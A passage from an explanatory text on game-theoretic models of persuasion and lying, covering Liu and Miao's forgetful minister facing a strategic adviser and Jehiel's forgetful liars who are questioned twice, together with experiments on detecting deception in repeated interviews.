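The solution is a protocol with two final memory states, one for building and one for not building. In every other state, the minister is still listening but will not build if the adviser stops. Liu and Miao call such a protocol parsimonious.

The minister then always refuses if the adviser stops early, but may still reach the final state for building if the adviser continues. Continuing is therefore always a best reply, so the adviser keeps delivering surveys whether or not the barrier is needed. With three memory states, the minister's decision depends only on the first survey and is right 70 percent of the time.

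Liu and Miao prove that no other kind of protocol does better than parsimonious ones. They do this by turning any protocol into a parsimonious one, step by step, without making the minister worse off.

1. If the minister can wander among some memory states forever, the adviser will wait for the one with the highest chance of building and stop there. The minister loses nothing by making that state final.
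2. If more than two states are final, the minister can drop one whose chance of building lies between the others. Instead of entering it, they choose at random between the final states with the highest and lowest chances, using odds that give the same overall chance. This frees a memory state.
3. The adviser may stop in some state only when the barrier is needed, or only when it is not, so that stopping itself gives something away. Both players' payoffs are linear in the chance of building in that state. The minister can therefore change this chance in whichever direction helps, until the adviser is indifferent between stopping and continuing or the chance equals that of a final state. The adviser may then act in the same way whatever the truth, and the state becomes either final or an ordinary listening state.
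4. Finally, the minister sets the chance of building to one in one final state and to zero everywhere else. If that doesn't help, deciding on the prior alone is at least as good as the original protocol.

The third step is surprising because it means the minister gains nothing from the adviser's private knowledge of whether the barrier is needed, and all the useful information comes from the surveys.

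### The cost is one memory state

Without an opponent, a minister with m memory states can make the odds in favour of the barrier nearly γᵐ⁻¹ times as high when they end up "for" as when they end up "against". In a parsimonious protocol, the minister is still listening in only m − 2 of those states, which allow a factor of at most γᵐ⁻³. The survey that tips the minister into a final state also contains information, which adds one more factor of γ. The total is therefore at most γᵐ⁻², the same limit as for a minister with one fewer memory state and no opponent.

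With even priors and surveys of accuracy q, the minister's best chance of being right is therefore qᵐ⁻²/(qᵐ⁻² + (1 − q)ᵐ⁻²). The table gives the values for q = 0.7.

| Memory states | Surveys run on regardless | Adviser controls the surveys |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.700 | 0.500 |
| 3 | 0.845 | 0.700 |
| 4 | 0.927 | 0.845 |
| 5 | 0.967 | 0.927 |

With four memory states the value is 0.49/(0.49 + 0.09), and with five it is 0.343/(0.343 + 0.027). The loss from facing a strategic adviser falls as memory grows, from 20 percentage points with two memory states to 4 with five.

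If the minister starts out 80 percent sure that the barrier is not needed, three memory states raise the chance of a right decision only from 0.800 to 0.805, while five raise it to 0.943. The adviser would also prefer this minister to have more memory. According to Liu and Miao's formula for the adviser's payoff, the minister builds 6.5 percent of the time with three memory states and 19.6 percent of the time with five. If the prior had favoured the barrier, the adviser would have preferred a minister with less memory.

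### Hesitating before the decision

A minister with four or more memory states can approach the values in the table but not reach them, and can get close only by being very reluctant to take the last step.

With five memory states, the minister starts in the middle one. Surveys move them up and down among the three listening states, numbered 2, 3 and 4. After another "needed" survey in state 4, the minister makes the final decision to build with only a small probability, ε (epsilon), and otherwise stays there. The same applies to state 2 and the decision not to build. The table shows how accuracy and the length of the process depend on ε, again for surveys that are right 70 percent of the time.

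| Chance of taking the last step (ε) | Average number of surveys | Chance of being right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.4 | 0.845 |
| 0.1 | 23 | 0.915 |
| 0.01 | 215 | 0.926 |
| Approaching 0 | No limit | Approaching 0.927 |

When ε is 1, the minister decides as soon as one answer is two surveys ahead. When ε is small, a misleading run of surveys is likely to be reversed before the minister acts on it, and waiting longer is as useful as adding one more survey to the tally. But if ε were zero, the minister would never decide. Liu and Miao prove that, in the limit of every sequence of parsimonious protocols that approaches the best payoff, the minister commits only from the listening state that most favours the decision, only after the strongest kind of evidence for it, and even then very rarely.

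Liu and Miao compare this with the last-minute doubts that psychologists observe in people about to commit themselves. Psychologists have proposed and tested many explanations for these doubts, but Liu and Miao know of none based on whether the person's information came from someone with an interest in the outcome. The model could be tested in an experiment, but it has not been yet.

The gain from hesitating also depends on surveys being free and waiting doing no harm. Increasing the number of surveys from 23 to 215 raises the minister's accuracy by about one percentage point. A minister who had to pay for surveys, or whose river might flood in the meantime, would presumably stop well before 215.

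### Tuning out and disagreeing

Once the minister has reached a final state, no survey can change their mind, even if it is free and informative. In the model, the minister stops reconsidering because one who was always willing to reconsider would eventually be persuaded to build, not out of laziness or impatience. This makes some wrong decisions permanent. With five memory states and surveys that are 70 percent accurate, about 7 percent of decisions are wrong in the limit, whether or not the barrier is needed.

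The minister chooses in advance the memory state at which to stop listening. This stopping point might be called a threshold, but it has little in common with the thresholds of an interval equilibrium, which are the needs at which the adviser is indifferent between two messages. At the stopping point, the adviser is not indifferent and sends no messages.

Because the last step is random, two ministers who follow the same protocol and read the same surveys can reach opposite decisions. If both use the five-state protocol with a very small ε, they move up and down together until one commits. The other keeps listening and usually moves back and forth many more times before committing. The chance that they disagree is then about 2 × 0.927 × 0.073, or 13.5 percent. With four memory states, it is about 26 percent. Liu and Miao prove that the chance of disagreement does not vanish as the protocol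 approaches the best payoff, provided there are at least four memory states and the evidence is strong enough to overcome the prior. With three memory states, the best protocol may involve no randomness, in which case ministers who see the same survey agree.

The two citizens in Wilson's example disagree because they start with different opinions, and enough further evidence could still lead them to agree. Liu and Miao's ministers start with the same opinion, but if they reach different decisions, no further evidence can bring them back to agreement.

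### What the minister must be able to promise

The result depends on the minister keeping to the announced protocol. Suppose the minister with five memory states is in state 4, one step from building, and the adviser stops commissioning surveys. Given how often the minister would be in state 4 when the barrier is needed and when it is not, the probability that it is needed is about 84 percent when ε is small. Under the protocol, the minister must still refuse to build. A minister who reconsidered would build, and an adviser who expected this would stop commissioning surveys as soon as the minister reached state 4, whether or not the barrier was needed. The protocol therefore prevents manipulation through a threat that the minister would not want to carry out.

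The threat doesn't have to be absolute. Even if the barrier is not needed, an adviser who keeps going has about a 7 percent chance of getting it, so the adviser would still have a reason to continue if the minister built in state 4 with a smaller probability than that. But this is far from building whenever the evidence favours it. Liu and Miao point out that public changes to the protocol would do less harm than private ones. A theory that allowed private changes would also need to include an account of how a forgetful person can plan to deviate from a rule and remember the plan.

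Commitment of this kind is easier to imagine for an institution than for a person. A regulator can publish its procedure, close the file after a decision, and refuse applications whose sponsors stop the trials early. Liu and Miao use the example of the US Food and Drug Administration. A drug company often knows far more about its product than the agency does, but must run trials under the agency's rules. For individuals, Liu and Miao suggest that evolution or adaptation may have shaped the protocol, but this is harder to check.

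The adviser also knows the protocol. If the minister could keep it secret, they could choose at random among several protocols, and a single protocol with random moves can't always reproduce the effect of that choice. Liu and Miao leave this case open. They show that a parsimonious protocol is unaffected by whether the adviser sees the minister's memory state, only the survey results, or the whole history, because continuing is a best reply in every case.

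A minister who could hide their memory state might do better with another protocol, but no protocol can beat the best result without an opponent. With five memory states, the minister can already guarantee a result as close as they like to 0.927, and hiding their state could not raise this above 0.967.

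## Senders who forget their own lies

Suppose now that the adviser, rather than the minister, forgets, but only after lying. An adviser who reports the true need can give the same answer a month later because they still know the need, but one who made up a figure has to remember it. Jehiel (2021), in *Communication with forgetful liars*, studied how much a receiver can learn by asking such a sender the same question twice. If the possible needs are close together, the minister learns almost everything, even from an adviser who wants as much money as possible. This result depends on what liars believe they said as well as on their forgetting.

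### Asking the same question twice

The need takes one of a finite number of values, and the minister knows how likely each one is. The adviser sees the need and answers two questions about it in turn. An answer can name any possible need or be something else, such as "I don't know". Words have a literal meaning in this model, so any answer other than the true need is a lie. The minister then sets the budget, and the minister's loss is the squared difference between the budget and the need.

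An adviser who tells the truth the first time remembers doing so, while one who lies forgets what they said but still knows the need. With perfect memory, a liar could repeat the first answer, and Jehiel notes that the outcomes would then be the same as in Crawford and Sobel's game with one message. In that case, an adviser who only wants money would convey nothing, however often the minister asked.

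The minister responds to the two answers as follows.

- If both answers name the same need, the minister spends the average need of the advisers who answer in this way in equilibrium. If no adviser would, the minister believes the figure, because there is a tiny chance that the adviser is someone who always tells the truth.
- If the answers conflict in a way that no adviser's would in equilibrium, the minister assumes the worst and spends nothing.

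Each lie also costs the adviser a tiny amount, so an adviser who is otherwise indifferent tells the truth.

### What liars think they said

Let p(s) be the probability that the need is s, and σ(m | s) the probability that an adviser who sees s gives m as the first answer. After a lie, the adviser believes that the first answer was m with probability

Σ p(s)σ(m | s) / Σ Σ p(s)σ(m′ | s),

where the sum above the line runs over all needs s other than m, and the double sum runs over all needs s and all answers m′ other than s. This is the probability that an adviser tells the particular lie m, divided by the probability that an adviser lies at all. The liar's own need doesn't affect the belief, so all liars hold the same one.

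A forgetful but otherwise rational liar would use their knowledge of the need and of their own habits. They would believe that they had said m with probability

σ(m | s) / Σ σ(m′ | s),

where the sum runs over all answers m′ other than s.

Suppose only two needs, 0 and 10 million, lead to lies, and they are equally likely. Advisers who see 0 always claim 40 million, and those who see 10 million always claim 100 million. When asked again, an adviser who saw 0 thinks they are equally likely to have said "forty" or "one hundred" if they follow the first formula, but knows they said "forty" if they follow the second.

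Jehiel has in mind people who are rarely in the adviser's position and have learned about lying from other people's cases. They know which lies others told but not what the truth was in each case. He argues that in criminal investigations, a suspect's lies often come to light well before the full facts do. Here people apply a form of the analogy-based reasoning described earlier to their own past words.

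### Why everyone tells the same lie

Advisers who want as much money as possible all have the same goal after lying, and the same belief about their first answer. If none of them randomises, they therefore all give the same second answer. An adviser who had first told a different lie would contradict themselves. So every liar tells the same lie both times, and can be sure of what they said because every other liar tells it too.

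The common lie must also be some adviser's true need. If all the advisers who said "I don't know" were lying, the one with the highest need would do better by telling the truth twice, and the others would then follow, as in verifiable disclosure.

For example, suppose that the need is 0, 10, 40, 70 or 100 million, with equal probability. There is then one equilibrium for each possible lie. These flood barrier examples use Jehiel's conditions with new numbers.

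| The common lie | Needs at which advisers tell it | Budget after hearing it twice | Receiver's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 0 | 5 million | 0.0010 |
| 40 million | 0 and 10 million | 16.7 million | 0.0173 |
| 70 million | 0 and 10 million | 26.7 million | 0.0573 |
| 100 million | 0 and 10 million | 36.7 million | 0.1213 |

Asking twice always helps, since the minister would lose 0.1384 with no adviser, but how much it helps depends on which lie is customary, and the model doesn't determine that. In the last row, an adviser who sees 40 million gets 40 million by being honest, which is better than the 36.7 million from lying. An adviser who really needs 100 million also gets only 36.7 million, because the minister can't tell them from the liars. Naming another figure would not help, because when asked again they would believe they had said "one hundred" and contradict themselves.

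Jehiel compares this to a disclosure model by Ronald Dye (1985), in which most people can prove what they know, but someone who knows nothing can't prove their ignorance. In Jehiel's model, an adviser whose true need happens to match the popular lie can't prove that the need is real. The liars in his model are advisers with low needs, whereas in Kartik's model of lying costs, advisers with high needs bunch at the top figure.

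There is also an equilibrium in which nobody lies, because a liar would believe that they had said "zero" and so would gain nothing. Jehiel calls this equilibrium fragile. If liars thought there was even a small chance that they had named any other need, advisers who see a need of zero would start lying.

### When contradictions occur

In these equilibria no adviser contradicts themselves, and fear of doing so keeps most of them honest. Contradictions do occur if liars choose at random between several lies.

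With the same five needs, there is an equilibrium in which advisers who see 0 or 10 million lie. They answer each question independently, saying "seventy" 72 percent of the time and "one hundred" 28 percent of the time. The minister spends 36.9 million after hearing "seventy" twice and 87.1 million after hearing "one hundred" twice. Liars contradict themselves 40 percent of the time, and the minister then spends 5 million, the average of 0 and 10 million. Liars get 28 million on average with either answer, more than they would get by being honest.

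When advisers contradict themselves, the minister can infer that their needs are small, because only liars forget and only advisers with small needs lie. The minister's loss is 0.0685, lower than when everyone lies by claiming 100 million but higher than when the only lie is a claim of 70 million.

### When nearly the whole truth comes out

Jehiel proves that in every equilibrium without randomisation, the minister's loss approaches zero as the possible needs get closer together, provided that no need becomes far more likely than the others. The same holds for the kind of randomised equilibrium just described. The table shows the case where the lie is always 100 million and all needs are equally likely.

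| Step between possible needs | Needs at which advisers lie | Budget after "one hundred" twice | Receiver's loss | Loss with no adviser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 0 to 30 million | 32 million | 0.0571 | 0.1000 |
| 1 million | 0 to 12 million | 12.7 million | 0.0083 | 0.0850 |
| 0.1 million | 0 to 4.3 million | 4.3 million | 0.0009 | 0.0835 |

Every adviser whose need is below the budget for "one hundred" prefers to lie. That budget must equal the average need of everyone who says "one hundred". The liars all need less than this, so only the adviser who really needs 100 million can raise the average enough. As the steps between possible needs get smaller, there are more potential liars but still only one such adviser, so the budget has to fall until few advisers want to lie. The adviser who needs 100 million then gets almost nothing and bears most of the remaining loss.

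The proviso about probabilities matters. Suppose that the need is 100 million with probability 1/5, and is otherwise equally likely to be any amount between zero and 100 million. Then, however small the steps, every adviser with a need below 50 million claims 100 million, and the minister responds to that claim by spending 50 million.

### An adviser with a fixed bias

When the adviser's ideal budget rises with the need, liars can tell different lies even if nobody randomises. They all still have the same belief about their first answer, but they no longer want the same budget, so they may choose different second answers.

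Jehiel shows this with four equally likely states. Suppose the states are needs of 0, 10, 90 and 100 million, and the adviser wants to spend 8 million more than the minister does. In one equilibrium, advisers who see 0 or 10 million say "ten" twice, those who see 90 or 100 million say "one hundred" twice, and the minister spends 5 or 95 million. An adviser who sees 90 million and has lied thinks it equally likely that they first said "ten" or "one hundred". Saying "ten" now would get them 5 million at best, so they say "one hundred". An adviser who sees 0 says "ten" for the corresponding reason. Both liars repeat their first answer because they still know the need and can work out from it what to say.

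This outcome requires no forgetting, since it is also the best equilibrium when the minister asks once. Forgetting makes better equilibria possible. If "ten" is the only lie that advisers tell, an adviser who sees 90 million and exaggerates would later say "ten" and contradict themselves. That adviser therefore tells the truth, and the minister's loss falls from 0.0025 to 0.0013.

In general, advisers who see higher needs tell the lies that bring larger budgets, as they do in an interval equilibrium. But advisers can be honest at some needs between those at which they lie. With a bias of 5 million, equally likely needs in steps of 1 million, and "one hundred" as the only lie, advisers lie if they see needs from 41 to 50 million. The minister spends 50.5 million after "one hundred", which these advisers prefer to the budget the truth would bring. Advisers who see smaller needs find 50.5 million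 too large, and those who see greater needs find it too small. The loss is 0.0028, compared with 0.0159 in the standard example with the same bias.

Multiple lies are also possible only if the needs are far enough apart. Jehiel finds that if the adviser always wants at least some fixed amount more than the minister, and the gaps between needs are small enough, there can be only one lie, and the minister again learns nearly everything.

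### Liars who know their own habits

The outcome changes completely if forgetful liars know how they usually lie. Suppose that an adviser who sees a need of 10 million claims 90, one who sees 20 million claims 80, and so on, while advisers who see high needs are honest. An adviser who sees 10 million doesn't remember saying "ninety", but can work it out from the need and the habit. If all needs are equally likely, the minister spends 50 million on hearing any figure twice, as if there were no adviser, however small the steps between needs.

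The equilibria with a single lie remain possible in this case, but Jehiel points out that many others also appear. The right formula depends on the sender's experience. A suspect whom the police question only once may not know their own general pattern of lying, but an adviser who negotiates a budget every year probably does, and can mislead the minister without remembering any individual lie.

Other changes to the liar's belief matter much less. If liars know that they lied, and so rule out having told the truth, the equilibria without randomising are the same. If they have instead learned from everyone's first answers, without knowing which were lies, there is still only one lie in equilibrium. However, some of the smaller lies may no longer be possible in equilibrium, and full honesty is no longer an equilibrium.

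Unlike the minister in Liu and Miao's model, a minister who makes promises can be worse off. Suppose the minister commits to spending any figure that the adviser gives twice. Every adviser can then say "one hundred" both times, and nobody forgets this lie because everyone tells it. If all levels of need are equally likely and closely spaced, the loss is 0.33, four times the loss from ignoring the adviser. Without the promise, the minister would spend only 50 million if every adviser said "one hundred", and advisers with greater needs would go back to telling the truth.

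### Questioning suspects

Jehiel applies the model to criminal investigations, where the state is how innocent the suspect is. Because a guilty person who claims to be innocent is unlikely to forget having said so, Jehiel considers a version in which liars remember the overall claim but not its details.

In the flood barrier example, suppose the need is the cost of concrete plus the cost of pumps. The minister first asks for both figures in random order, and later asks for one of them, chosen at random. Liars can't recall either figure, and they believe the one requested follows the distribution of figures that liars name first. This belief is the same for concrete and pumps, so they give the same answer for both. A lie is therefore safe only if its two parts are equal, such as 50 million each. If liars used two different totals, the halves would differ and some liars would contradict themselves,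 so again only one lie is possible in equilibrium.

If the minister always asks about concrete the second time, lying is easy. A liar can claim any total, put all of it under pumps, and later answer consistently that the concrete costs nothing. Unpredictable questions prevent this, but even they fail if liars know their own habits, since someone who always splits the claim equally can reconstruct any lie from its total.

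Repeated questioning can also work on a suspect who forgets nothing, if the investigator has evidence. In *Designing Interrogations* (Ispano and Vida, 2023), the suspect knows whether they are guilty and roughly how strong the evidence is, and the evidence may disprove a lie. A back-and-forth interrogation in which the investigator discloses evidence does as well as the best procedure the investigator could commit to in advance.

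### Experiments on repeated interviews

Nobody appears to have tested Jehiel's game in a laboratory, but psychologists have studied whether liars contradict themselves more often than truth-tellers do. Early experiments found no difference, apparently because liars took care to repeat what they had said.

*Learning to Detect Deception from Evasive Answers and Inconsistencies across Repeated Interviews* explains why liars in studies by Pär Anders Granhag and Leif Strömwall could do this. The liars knew there would be more interviews and could rehearse for them. The first interview came immediately after the event, and the questions covered only its central features, so the liars could anticipate them. These conditions resemble the version of the model in which the minister always asks about concrete.

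*Strategic Interviewing to Detect Deception* (2016) reports an experiment that removed these advantages. The interviewers asked specific questions, some about minor details, demanded quick answers, and didn't warn participants about the second interview. Liars were then less consistent and more evasive than truth-tellers. Consistency alone identified about 70 percent of participants correctly, while the interviewers' judgments were right 54 percent of the time. *The effect of credibility assessment techniques on consistency and subsequent memory* describes another experiment in which truth-tellers also gave more consistent accounts than liars in interviews a week apart.

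The evidence for unusual questions is mixed. Jehiel cites an experiment by Aldert Vrij and colleagues in which participants described a staged event, some of them in reverse order. According to *Advancing Lie Detection by Inducing Cognitive Load on Liars*, the reversed accounts contained more signs of lying, and observers noticed them. But the review adds that liars could practise telling their story backwards, or base an alibi on something that happened to them on another occasion. *A reverse order interview does not aid deception detection regarding intentions* found that when people described their plans, reversing the order made truth-tellers seem to be thinking much harder and liars only a little harder, so observers were less accurate at recognising truth-tellers.

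These experiments measure signs of lying in what people say. Jehiel's main prediction is that expecting a second question deters people from lying in the first place. The experimenters told participants whether to lie, so their results can't test that prediction.

### How well the memory assumptions hold

The model assumes that lies are harder to remember than the truth. Most of the evidence supports this, but *The role of individual features of memory and impulsiveness* describes a study by Miri Besken that found the opposite. Participants gave true or false answers to general knowledge questions and expected to remember the true ones better, but recalled more of the false ones.

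What senders remember also depends on the kind of lie they tell. According to *Research on the Effects of Lying on Memory*, denying something or pretending not to remember it leads to forgetting, while inventing a story leads people to "remember" things that never happened. An adviser who invents a figure is telling the second kind of lie. Jehiel says future models should distinguish between ordinary lies and lies of omission.

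His liar may not even know that they lied. *More Lies Lead to More Memory Impairments in Daily Life* gives some support for this, strange as it seems after a deliberate deception. Participants falsely denied buying items on a shopping list and later forgot that they had lied about them. The assumption that liars always remember the truth is more doubtful. In the experiment with interviews a week apart, people who had lied in the first interview recalled fewer accurate details when they later tried to be truthful.

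The adviser must also foresee the forgetting, because the fear of contradicting themselves deters them from lying. Surveys in *Public beliefs on the relationship between lying and memory* (2021) found that people expect lying to impair memory but don't know in what way. An adviser who didn't foresee the forgetting would lie and contradict themselves more often. The minister would then learn less from honest reports and more from catching liars.

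The most fragile assumption is that honest advisers never misremember. In the equilibria with a single lie, liars don't contradict themselves, so if honest advisers occasionally did, every contradiction would come from an honest adviser. In the five-need example where the lie is 100 million, honest advisers have needs of 40, 70 and 100 million. A minister who knew only that two answers conflicted would have to spend the average of these needs, 70 million, however rare such slips were. Liars would then contradict themselves on purpose, and the equilibrium would no longer hold. Jehiel acknowledges that equilibria without randomising require a low budget after an unexpected contradiction.

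The equilibrium with two lies is more robust to honest mistakes because liars produce many contradictions. If honest advisers contradicted themselves by mistake 2 percent of the time and nobody else changed their behaviour, the average need behind a contradiction would rise only from 5 to 9.5 million. Truth-tellers do make such mistakes in practice. In the 2016 experiment, innocent participants were somewhat less consistent about minor details than about central ones, and an investigator has to ask about minor details to catch a liar who has rehearsed.
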